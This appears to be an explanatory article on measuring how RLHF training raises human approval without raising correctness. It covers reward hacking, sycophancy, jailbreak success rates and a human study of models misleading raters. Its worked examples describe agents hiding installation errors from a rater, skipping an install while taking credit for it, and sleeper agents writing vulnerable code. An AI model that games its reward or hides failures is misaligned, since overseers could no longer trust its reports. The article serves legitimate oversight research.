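# Measuring rater exploitation: comparing gains in human approval with verified correctness

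## Why approval can rise without correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard stage in building chat assistants, trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can still say which answers look good to them. These people, called raters, have limited time, information or skill, so they sometimes accept wrong answers. If training makes such mistakes more frequent, ratings rise while the answers get no better, and a developer who watches only the ratings will mistake this for progress. Rater exploitation is a rise in accepted wrong answers caused by training on approval, or on an automatic stand-in for approval. To measure it, an evaluator has raters judge outputs from before and after training and checks the same outputs against a stronger standard.

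RLHF has three steps. First, people rate outputs, either by marking each one right or wrong or by comparing two and picking the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how people would rate the answer. For comparisons, they usually assume the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The model before this last step is the initial model, and the model after it is the trained model.

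### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that loose accounts of RLHF conflate. It also tests, with paid raters, whether approval can rise without correctness. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a working program or a right answer. Checking it requires a reference such as experts without a time limit or a full test suite, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human rating is one rater's verdict, often given under time pressure. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training optimises in place of live ratings, most often the reward model's output. It is the only one of the three that acts on the model during training.

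Reward hacking is raising the training score without doing the intended task better. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines it in a way that a program can check. An answer is a hack when its proxy reward is at or above one threshold and its true reward is at or below another. In coding, for instance, a hack passes the tests used in training but fails a fuller test suite. This definition does not include the human rating, which is what matters for rater exploitation.

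Human approval can rise along with the proxy reward, even when correctness does not, because raters and the reward model share weaknesses. Raters tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering, even flawed ones. A reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preferences, because a rating does not record the reason behind it. *Alignment Tampering* makes this point about bias. If a model's biased answers are also its better-written ones, annotators choose them for their quality, and the reward model cannot distinguish which of the two features led to the choice. Training then produces more answers with the rewarded features, and new raters tend to approve them because they share the original raters' weaknesses.

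The size of this effect depends on what the initial model already produces. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the ideal case, in which training finds the exact optimum. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favors higher reward. Let p be the share of the initial model's answers that have some bad feature, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(βr) over its answers with and without that feature. After training, the share is p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀), which exceeds p exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

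Suppose the initial model always gets a question wrong, but 20% of its answers are convincing enough that raters accept them. The rest are clumsy, and raters reject them. If the proxy reward is 1 for a convincing answer and 0 for a clumsy one, and β is 2, training multiplies the relative weight of convincing answers by e², or about 7.4. Their share rises from 20% to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%, so approval more than triples while correctness stays at zero. If some of the initial answers had been correct and scored well, training would have raised their share too, which is why RLHF often does improve answers.

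Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Because the model was instructed to write the endorsing answers, the percentage measures the reward models' preferences, not how often a deployed assistant errs.

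A reward can also diverge from correctness late in a run that began well. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training in which a language model judged solutions by answering questions about them. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model being trained had learned to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions. Mixing in a small share of prompts with known answers, 1% in one version, prevented the collapse.

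No person was fooled in that experiment, and Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting a proxy is easier and less harmful than fooling people. It is easier partly because many proxies are crude. They cite a summariser whose barely readable text scored well on a word-overlap measure. Training also optimises the proxy reward directly but doesn't use human ratings, so an exploit fools people only if it carries over from the proxy to them. It is less harmful because people can discard unreadable text when they see it, but they lose that safeguard once the exploit works on them too.

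### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can make mistakes without being careless or biased. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models a rater who judges sensibly but sees only part of what the system did. The rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these judgments as if the rater had seen everything. Its optimum is therefore the policy (the rule by which the system acts) with the highest apparent value, J_obs, which may not be the one with the highest true value, J.

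Two errors connect these quantities. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counted as zero where it does not; the underestimation error is the same in the other direction. With both averaged over what a policy does, J_obs − J equals overestimation minus underestimation. Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparison with a reference policy:

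- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. It pays a real cost to look as good as it is.

Their main theorem compares the policy that RLHF favours with the truly best policy. If the favoured policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not the one that looks best, then the favoured policy shows at least one of the two failures. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger, and that difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a lower bound on how far the evaluation error must shift in the inferior policy's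 favour, which is at least as much as that policy loses in true value.

In the worked example, an agent must install Nvidia graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that runs on them, in a user's terminal. The rater sees only the log. The agent can skip the CUDA step, attempt it normally, or run the install command with a suffix that discards error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without the suffix. If a normal attempt fails, the log shows an error and the rater marks the agent down. If an attempt with the suffix fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, just as when the agent skips the step, so the rater has to guess which happened.

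Suppose a visible failure is worse than skipping the installation by f, and a hidden failure is worse than skipping by f + h, where h is the added harm of leaving the user uninformed. A rater who sees a silent log and gives probability p_hide to a hidden failure deducts p_hide × (f + h), compared with f for a visible failure. Hiding therefore scores better than normal logging whenever p_hide is below f/(f + h), although it is truly worse by h each time the installation fails. With f = 5 and h = 1, the rater would need to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before normal logging scored better. Lang and colleagues ran this example with a simulated rater, and the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to open logging exactly at the threshold predicted by their theory.

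A more suspicious rater does not always solve the problem. In a companion example, the agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and normal logging prints nothing when the installation succeeds. When the rater was 90% confident that no output meant success, RLHF produced an agent that skipped the installation and took credit for it. When the rater was only 10% confident, RLHF produced an agent that engaged in overjustification by printing long logs the rater did not want to read.

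The theorem applies quite directly to right and wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer has the value 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects each answer. The overestimation error is then 1 when the rater accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. But the theorem assumes unlimited comparison data and uses the truly best policy as its reference, whereas an experiment can only compare the trained model with the initial one. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the truly best policy has a positive overestimation error. So raters will accept some wrong answers even when nothing has gone wrong in training, and the evidence for exploitation has to be an increase in accepted wrong answers.

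Training might be able to account for what the rater cannot see. When Lang and colleagues built the simulated rater's beliefs into the learning procedure, it found the best policy in three of four test cases that ordinary RLHF had got wrong. This method requires knowing the rater's beliefs, and Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended work in natural language.

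### The sycophancy finding

The best-known early evidence that real raters have weaknesses of this kind concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants then in use and looked for a cause in Anthropic's data on which answers people preferred for helpfulness. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

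Sharma and colleagues then compared answers to users who stated one of 266 common misconceptions. One answer agreed persuasively and another corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the truthful answer higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic one 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the truthful answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had no internet access or other means of checking facts, and the sycophantic answers were unusually strong because Sharma and colleagues had prompted a model to write them and kept the best of 4,096 attempts by a reward model's score. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy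 and reduced others.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three preference datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved validation. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less validating answer from the share in which they preferred the more validating one. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and 1.5 in a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of it came from cases where agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones, but in Chatbot Arena it was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Some of the preference for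 agreement that Sharma and colleagues detected may therefore have come from raters siding with users who were right. Preference data alone cannot show whether a given training run taught a model to get raters to approve wrong answers.

### Training as an attack on the rater

RLHF can be viewed as an adversarial attack on the rater. In security research, an adversarial attack is a search for inputs that make a system err, such as a slightly altered photograph that a classifier mislabels. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) deliberately uses reinforcement learning this way, training a model to write answers that expose the weaknesses of large reward models. In RLHF, training acts as the attacker, and the attack succeeds when the rater accepts a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that raters accept can therefore be used as an attack success rate.

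The analogy is loose in one respect. An ordinary attacker tries to make the target fail, while RLHF also rewards correct answers, and the errors that raters accept are a by-product of the search for approval. The comparison also does not assume any intent in the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points to accounts in which whatever an evaluation omits stays neglected without any malicious agent. The definition of deceptive inflation likewise refers only to errors and scores, so an agent can meet it without representing the rater at all, as long as training reinforced the actions that hid its failures.

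What an experiment can show also depends on whether researchers induced the misleading behaviour. Wen and colleagues call such behaviour unintended when it arises under ordinary rewards, data and prompts, and intended when researchers have induced it through any of these. The sycophantic answers in the misconception contest were induced, because a prompt had asked for them. Hubinger and colleagues also induced the behaviour of their "sleeper agents", which they trained in 2024 to write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Induced cases can show whether raters can be fooled, but they leave open whether normal training would produce such answers. Detectors that work on induced cases may also fail on unintended ones. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of a model's internal activations that had identified the sleeper agents' flawed programs almost perfectly, and it did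 no better than chance on unintended errors.

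## Choosing the number to report

An evaluator who has raters' verdicts and reference checks for both models' outputs can compute several numbers, and these can support different conclusions. Most of them depend on three quantities. Correctness, p, is the share of outputs that pass the reference check. The true positive rate, t, is the share of correct outputs that raters accept. The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, which is the attack success rate described above.

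### Approval and the approval gap

Correct outputs make up p of the total, and raters accept a share t of them. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and raters accept a share f of those. The approval rate is therefore

approval = pt + (1 − p)f

Subtracting p gives the approval gap, the amount by which approval exceeds correctness:

approval gap = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

(1 − p)f is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and p(1 − t) is the share that are correct but rejected. In the model of Lang and colleagues, these are the average overestimation and underestimation errors. The gap is zero whenever the two kinds of mistake are equally common, no matter how many mistakes the raters make.

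Because rejected correct answers enter the formula with a minus sign, the gap also widens when raters stop rejecting them. Suppose that before training half the outputs are correct, and raters accept 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, and the gap is 0.05. After training, approval is 0.65 and correctness is still 0.50, so the gap has tripled to 0.15. Any of these changes would produce exactly that result:

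- f rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and t stays at 0.70.
- t rises from 0.70 to 0.90, and f stays at 0.40.
- t rises to 0.80, and f rises to 0.50.

Exploitation is clear only when f rises alone. If t alone rises, the trained model's correct answers have become easier to recognise, perhaps because it explains them better, and raters accept no more wrong answers than before. If both rise, accepted wrong answers grow from 20% to 25% of all outputs, but accepted correct answers grow by the same amount, from 35% to 40%. Most of that change comes from raters becoming more lenient towards all answers.

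Training usually changes correctness as well, and this can hide exploitation. If t and f stay at 0.70 and 0.40 while correctness rises by 10 points, approval rises by only 3 points, because raters already accepted 40% of the wrong answers that were replaced and they reject 30% of the correct answers that replaced them. The gap between approval and correctness therefore shrinks by 7 points, although the raters judge exactly as before. If correctness instead rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while f rises from 0.40 to 0.60, approval becomes 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66, and the gap goes from 0.05 to 0.06. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would see almost no change, though raters now accept 60% of wrong answers, up from 40%.

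To find out where a rise in approval came from, an evaluator can split it into parts. With p′ for correctness after training, Δ for a change, and t and f for the rates before training,

Δapproval = (t − f)Δp + p′Δt + (1 − p′)Δf

In the example above, approval rose by 11 points, 3 from better answers and 8 from the higher false positive rate. Wen and colleagues expected exploitation to appear as a rise in approval out of proportion to the rise in correctness. The first term of the formula shows what a proportionate rise would be. If the raters don't change, approval should rise by t − f for each unit rise in correctness, which is usually far less than one for one.

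### Leniency and discriminability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can distinguish leniency from a loss of judgment. It models an observer who gets some evidence on each trial and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the signal is a correct answer, the evidence is how convincing the answer seems, and reporting a signal means accepting the answer. Correct answers seem more convincing than wrong ones on average, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones.

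Two numbers describe such an observer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard estimators. In the notation used here they are

d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½[z(t) + z(f)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their spread. It measures discriminability, or how well the rater tells correct answers from wrong ones, and a rater who guesses has a d′ of zero. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means a lenient rater and a positive c a strict one.

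Before training, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is about 0.78. The three changes that looked identical in the approval gap now look quite different:

| | Before training | Only f rises | Only t rises | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, t | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate, f | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Approval | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
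| Approval gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total rater error | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.84 |
| Criterion, c | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.42 |

When only f rises, d′ falls to 0.27, and raters can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. When only t rises, d′ roughly doubles, and when both rise, it hardly changes. If raters only became more lenient, with d′ fixed at 0.78 and the threshold low enough to bring approval to 0.65, t would be 0.79 and f would be 0.51, almost exactly the values in the last column.

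The criterion, c, is a poor guide on its own because it falls in all three cases. It is the rater's threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, which moves when the answers change. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, the midpoint rises and c becomes more lenient, even if the rater's standards stay exactly the same.

Leniency in this technical sense does not have to come from the rater, because verdicts depend only on how far the evidence lies above or below the threshold. If training makes all answers more convincing by the same amount, t and f change exactly as they would if the rater had lowered the threshold. When raters judge a random mixture of outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote which, they have no obvious reason to apply a lower standard to one of them, so a shared rise in t and f most likely comes from the answers. Training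 would still have caused raters to accept more wrong answers, but this is less worrying because they separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before, and stricter instructions could in principle bring both rates back down.

Such shifts do happen in experiments on people who use AI answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered two-option factual questions after seeing an AI system's answer, which was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. If half the answers are correct, approval and the gap both rise by about 8 points, but more than two-thirds of the rise in approval comes from correct answers. Computed from these pooled rates, d′ goes from −0.33 to −0.17, so people did not get worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones,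 even though they agreed with more wrong answers. d′ is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

In the same experiment, by contrast, adding three links to sources but no explanation raised agreement with correct answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, which increased d′ from −0.33 to 0.15. Approval fell by about 2 points, again assuming that half the answers are correct, so a developer who tracked only approval would have judged the links slightly harmful.

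Longer answers can also make raters more lenient. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The explanations ranged from a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" to a paragraph with a median length of up to about 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people distinguished correct answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and their statistical test moderately favoured no difference. So if a trained model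 simply writes longer answers, an evaluator should expect f to rise somewhat even if raters discriminate no worse.

Discriminability can also fall while leniency stays the same. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who judged news headlines under time pressure had an estimated sensitivity of 1.17, compared with 1.44 without it, but were no more inclined to call headlines true. Raters usually work under a time limit, and a limit that suits short answers leaves less time per sentence for long ones.

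The AUC needs graded ratings, which also let an evaluator check the d′ formula's assumption that both distributions have the same spread. Yes-or-no verdicts are not enough for this check because they give only one pair of t and f. With confidence ratings, the evaluator can set the approval threshold at several levels and compute a pair for each. *Visual processing* uses ratings this way to estimate d_a, a version of d′ that drops the equal-spread assumption and matches d′ when the assumption holds. Wen and colleagues collected confidence on a five-point scale and counted only ratings above 50% as approval. They warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities, because their payments discouraged the "unsure" option, but the AUC uses only the order of the ratings.

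Small samples cause a separate problem because raters may accept every correct output, which makes z(t) infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2n), where n is the number of trials. *Face masks are less effective than sunglasses in masking face identity* applies it to a memory test. The correction keeps d′ finite, but the value then depends heavily on n.

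Neither d′ nor the AUC shows why a rater accepts a wrong answer. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists low sensitivity, a low threshold and myside bias, the readiness to believe claims that fit one's own views, as causes of accepting falsehoods. A sycophantic model could exploit myside bias by agreeing with what the rater already thinks. That would raise t on questions where the rater's initial view is right and f where it is wrong, so the overall figures could resemble general leniency. An evaluator who suspects this can record the rater's own answer before showing the model's, then compute t and f separately for outputs that agree with it and outputs that disagree.

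### What each measure is good for

The approval gap is easy to compute because it requires only an approval rate and a correctness rate, which can come from separate random samples of the same model's outputs. It is the right number for a developer who wants to know how far ratings overstate quality. It is weak evidence of exploitation, since it can rise without any exploitation and can stay flat when exploitation is occurring.

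Total rater error is the share of all verdicts that are mistaken:

total error = (1 − p)f + p(1 − t)

Total error is the sum of the two terms whose difference is the approval gap. To compute it, the evaluator must match each verdict with the reference check for the same output. It suits someone who plans to use the raters as a filter and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. But a rise in one kind of mistake can offset a fall in the other. When both t and f rise in the example, error stays at 0.35 because, per hundred outputs, raters accept 5 more wrong answers and reject 5 fewer correct ones. If a publication gives correctness, approval and total error but not f, a reader can calculate f, since the gap plus the error equals 2(1 − p)f.

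The difference t − f changes with a rater's leniency even when d′ is constant, so it can misrepresent discriminability, although it is simple and avoids the normal curve. At a d′ of 0.78, a neutral rater has a t of 0.65 and an f of 0.35, a difference of 0.30. A very lenient rater with the same d′ and a criterion of −1 has a t of 0.92 and an f of 0.73, a difference of 0.19. Judged by t − f, the lenient rater would seem more than a third worse at telling answers apart, even though both raters have the same ability.

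The change in f is the most direct measure of exploitation. Because f is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, it does not depend directly on the number of correct answers. It can still shift if training changes which errors remain, so Wen and colleagues compute it only on questions that both models got wrong. Reporting the change in f alone is risky, as a dispute in misinformation research shows.

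In the online game Bad News, players learn common tricks of misinformation by using them. Early evaluations found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, and researchers concluded that the game protected them. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that players who had become suspicious of all news would also rate fake headlines lower. Two of them re-analysed the available data with methods that separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from fake ones, from bias. In all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical in general without improving their discrimination. In one of the exceptions, the true headlines were so well known that their ratings were close to the maximum before the game, so it was impossible to see whether players had become more sceptical of them too.

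The other exception was an Indian study with about 1,000 participants. It used one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no change in discrimination. Their sample was too small to detect a very small effect, but large enough to detect one the size of the original result.

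The opposite mistake is to take any rise in f as proof that raters have been fooled, when they have only become more generous. The ceiling problem applies here too. Suppose raters already accept 98% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and their threshold falls by 0.3 units. f rises by 12 points, to 52%, while t rises by only about one point, to 99%. With a hundred correct outputs, that one point is a single verdict, and an evaluator who happened to miss it would conclude that the raters had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The two explanations are easier to separate on questions where t is well below 1 before training.

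The flip rate covers questions that the initial and trained models both answer wrongly and on which raters rejected the initial model's answer. It is the share of these questions on which raters accept the trained model's answer. It is closest to the everyday idea of a successful attack, in which a defence that held before now fails. It is easy to misread because some verdicts would change anyway. Wen and colleagues let each evaluator see a question only once, to prevent them from learning the answer, so any flip in their data is a difference between two people's verdicts.

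Suppose both models answer 100 questions wrongly, f is 0.40 for both, and the verdicts on the two answers to a question are independent. Raters reject 60 of the initial model's answers and accept the trained model's answer on 24 of those 60 questions, so the flip rate is 40% even though training has not changed f. Raters also reject the trained model's answer on 24 of the 40 questions where they accepted the initial model's. Subtracting these reverse flips from the flips and dividing by all 100 questions gives zero, which is the change in f on the same questions. The flip rate therefore adds little as a headline figure, but the flipped pairs are useful to read. Each pairs a wrong answer that raters rejected with one they accepted on the same question, so an evaluator can look for what changed.

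The most informative report gives p, t and f for each model, with the change in f as the main result and the change in t beside it. Readers can then calculate the gap, the total error and d′, and see whether acceptance of correct answers rose about as much as acceptance of wrong ones.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Because f is an attack success rate, comparing its values before and after training poses the same problems as comparing attacks in security research. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their main example is jailbreaking, the use of altered prompts or settings to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse.

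They distinguish an estimate from an estimand. The estimate is the number an experiment produces, such as the share of 100 harmful requests that succeeded, and the estimand is the quantity in the wider population that the estimate is supposed to approximate. A comparison is sound if the two estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each estimate is a valid measurement of its estimand. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one would lack conceptual coherence, and adding patients would not help. For rater exploitation, the estimand is the difference between two false positive rates over a population of questions and raters, which the evaluator has to specify.

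Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack. To set the success criterion in a study with raters, the evaluator must define both "wrong" and "accept". A rater who is 50% confident could be counted as accepting or not, and moving the confidence cutoff changes t and f for both models.

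The distribution of goals describes what the attacker tries to achieve. In jailbreaking, each goal is a harmful request that the researchers fix in advance. With raters, each goal is to get them to accept a wrong answer to a particular question, so it arises only if the model answers that question wrongly. The questions also determine how hard the goals are. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing success rates across types of harm, because one set of requests may be much harder than another. By the same reasoning, a higher f in programming than in reading comprehension does not show that training exploits programmers more.

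The conditions include everything else that makes the attack easier or harder, such as the raters' skill, time, tools and pay, and the reward and amount of optimisation used in training. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the target system itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. Ordinary RLHF is a direct attack on the reward model and a transfer attack on people. False positive rates for new raters and for the raters whose verdicts trained the reward model would therefore be measured under different conditions.

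The number of attempts the attacker gets matters just as much. An attack success rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that work, so a researcher can raise it by allowing more attempts per goal. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival. They had generated one response per request for the rival, but 392 for their own method, from which a scoring model chose the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues later took the plain requests from another study, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each from one of the most resistant models in that study. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88%,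 though with a different judge.

An evaluator using raters can collect several outputs per question or several verdicts per output. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, independently of the others. The false positive rate is 40% with one rater per answer. With five raters, it is 92% if one acceptance counts as success and 32% if success takes a majority. If the same 40% of wrong answers fool every rater and the rest fool none, all three rules give 40%. An evaluator should therefore use the same rule for both models, and the simplest is one output per question with one verdict. Picking the best of many outputs is a different attack. Sharma and colleagues chose their sycophantic answers from 4,096 attempts, so those answers show how convincing a wrong answer can be but don't measure how convincing it typically is.

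Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also distort the comparison. If α is the true share of successful attacks, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two systems with the same α will seem to differ in safety if the judge makes different errors on them. In their example, α is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the judge is more lenient towards the second. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method, because an overall accuracy figure would hide this difference.

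This formula gives approval when p replaces α and a rater replaces the judge. In jailbreaking research, the goal is to measure α, and the judge's errors make that harder, whereas an evaluator studying rater exploitation already has p from the reference check and wants to measure the rater's errors.

Errors in the reference check then distort the measured false positive rate. Suppose a share w of the outputs that fail the check are actually correct, and raters accept these at t, their usual rate for correct answers. If f is the rate at which they accept incorrect answers, the measured rate is (1 − w)f + wt. With f at 0.40 and t at 0.70, this is 0.40 when w is 0 and 0.46 when w is 0.2. So if training leads the model to write correct answers in a form the check does not recognise, and w rises from 0 to 0.2 as a result, the false positive rate will seem to rise by 6 points without any exploitation.

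The analogy with an attack is weakest for the input. A jailbreak starts from a fixed request, and researchers can submit that request unaltered to see how often it succeeds without the attack. With an initial and a trained model, only the question stays the same, and each model writes its own wrong answer. In a reading test with two options, models that answer wrongly must choose the same option, but they argue for it differently. In programming, the errors can differ too, since one program may fail nearly every test and another only a few unusual ones. Raters might accept the second more often because its flaw is harder to find, even if its presentation is no more persuasive. Seabrooke and colleagues could swap their headlines between the two tests to remove differences in difficulty. Here, removing the differences between the two sets of answers would remove the effect of training, which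 is what the evaluator wants to measure. A rise in f therefore reflects the effect of training on whole answers, including both subtler errors and more persuasive writing.

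## A human study of question answering and programming

Wen and colleagues measured this combined effect with paid raters on two tasks, reading comprehension and programming. They released the study in September 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Over about 150 hours, raters judged language model outputs from before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared each judgment with an answer key or a test suite.

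### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task uses QuALITY, a public set of questions about long stories and articles. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Each question originally had four options, and three to five people who read without a time limit determined the correct one. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. The model must choose one of the two and write an argument for its choice. Correctness depends only on the choice, not the argument, so random guessing would average 50%.

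In the programming task, the model writes Python programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems from the APPS collection. The reference check is a suite of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected result. Problems have 34 tests on average, and the study counts a program as correct only if it passes all of them.

### Models and proxy rewards

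Wen and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with seven billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). They first produced two initial models by training each to imitate examples. Llama 2 trained on 531 questions with answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, and DeepSeek-Coder trained on reference solutions to 2,148 programming problems. They then trained the initial models on 8,525 questions and 2,165 programming problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step.

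They trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, where each answer came with an argument written by a person or by GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts for a 2024 study of debate, telling the judges to do their best and setting no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons, on prompts of every kind. The general model matters more for judging ordinary practice, because developers widely use Chatbot Arena votes to evaluate their models.

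For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule that imitates raters. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged a program by running a few tests of their own, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The rule therefore gives a proxy reward of 1 if a program passes the two simplest tests in the APPS suite, even if it fails the other 32, and 0 otherwise. A test counts as simple if many of the initial model's programs pass it.

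The rule predicted raters' verdicts almost as well as another rater did. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters. Correctness had a correlation of 0.49 with the verdicts, so the two simple tests predicted raters' approval better than the full suite did. Some of the rule's agreement with raters is automatic, because every correct program passes the simple tests and raters approve many correct programs. The rule served only as a training reward, and all the results below come from human verdicts.

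### What the raters did

The raters for the reading task were freelancers from Upwork. They were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programming raters were students who already knew Python. Most studied computer science or electronic engineering, and some had done competitive programming.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming and had each of them judge ten practice outputs. They then dropped readers whose accuracy was very low, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and programmers who submitted text in the style of ChatGPT or tested programs with malformed inputs. This left 35 readers and 10 programmers. The screening affects the size of the measured effect as well as the quality of the verdicts. Someone who agrees with everything accepts every wrong answer before and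 after the model is trained, so a panel with many such people would have shown a smaller rise in the share of wrong answers accepted.

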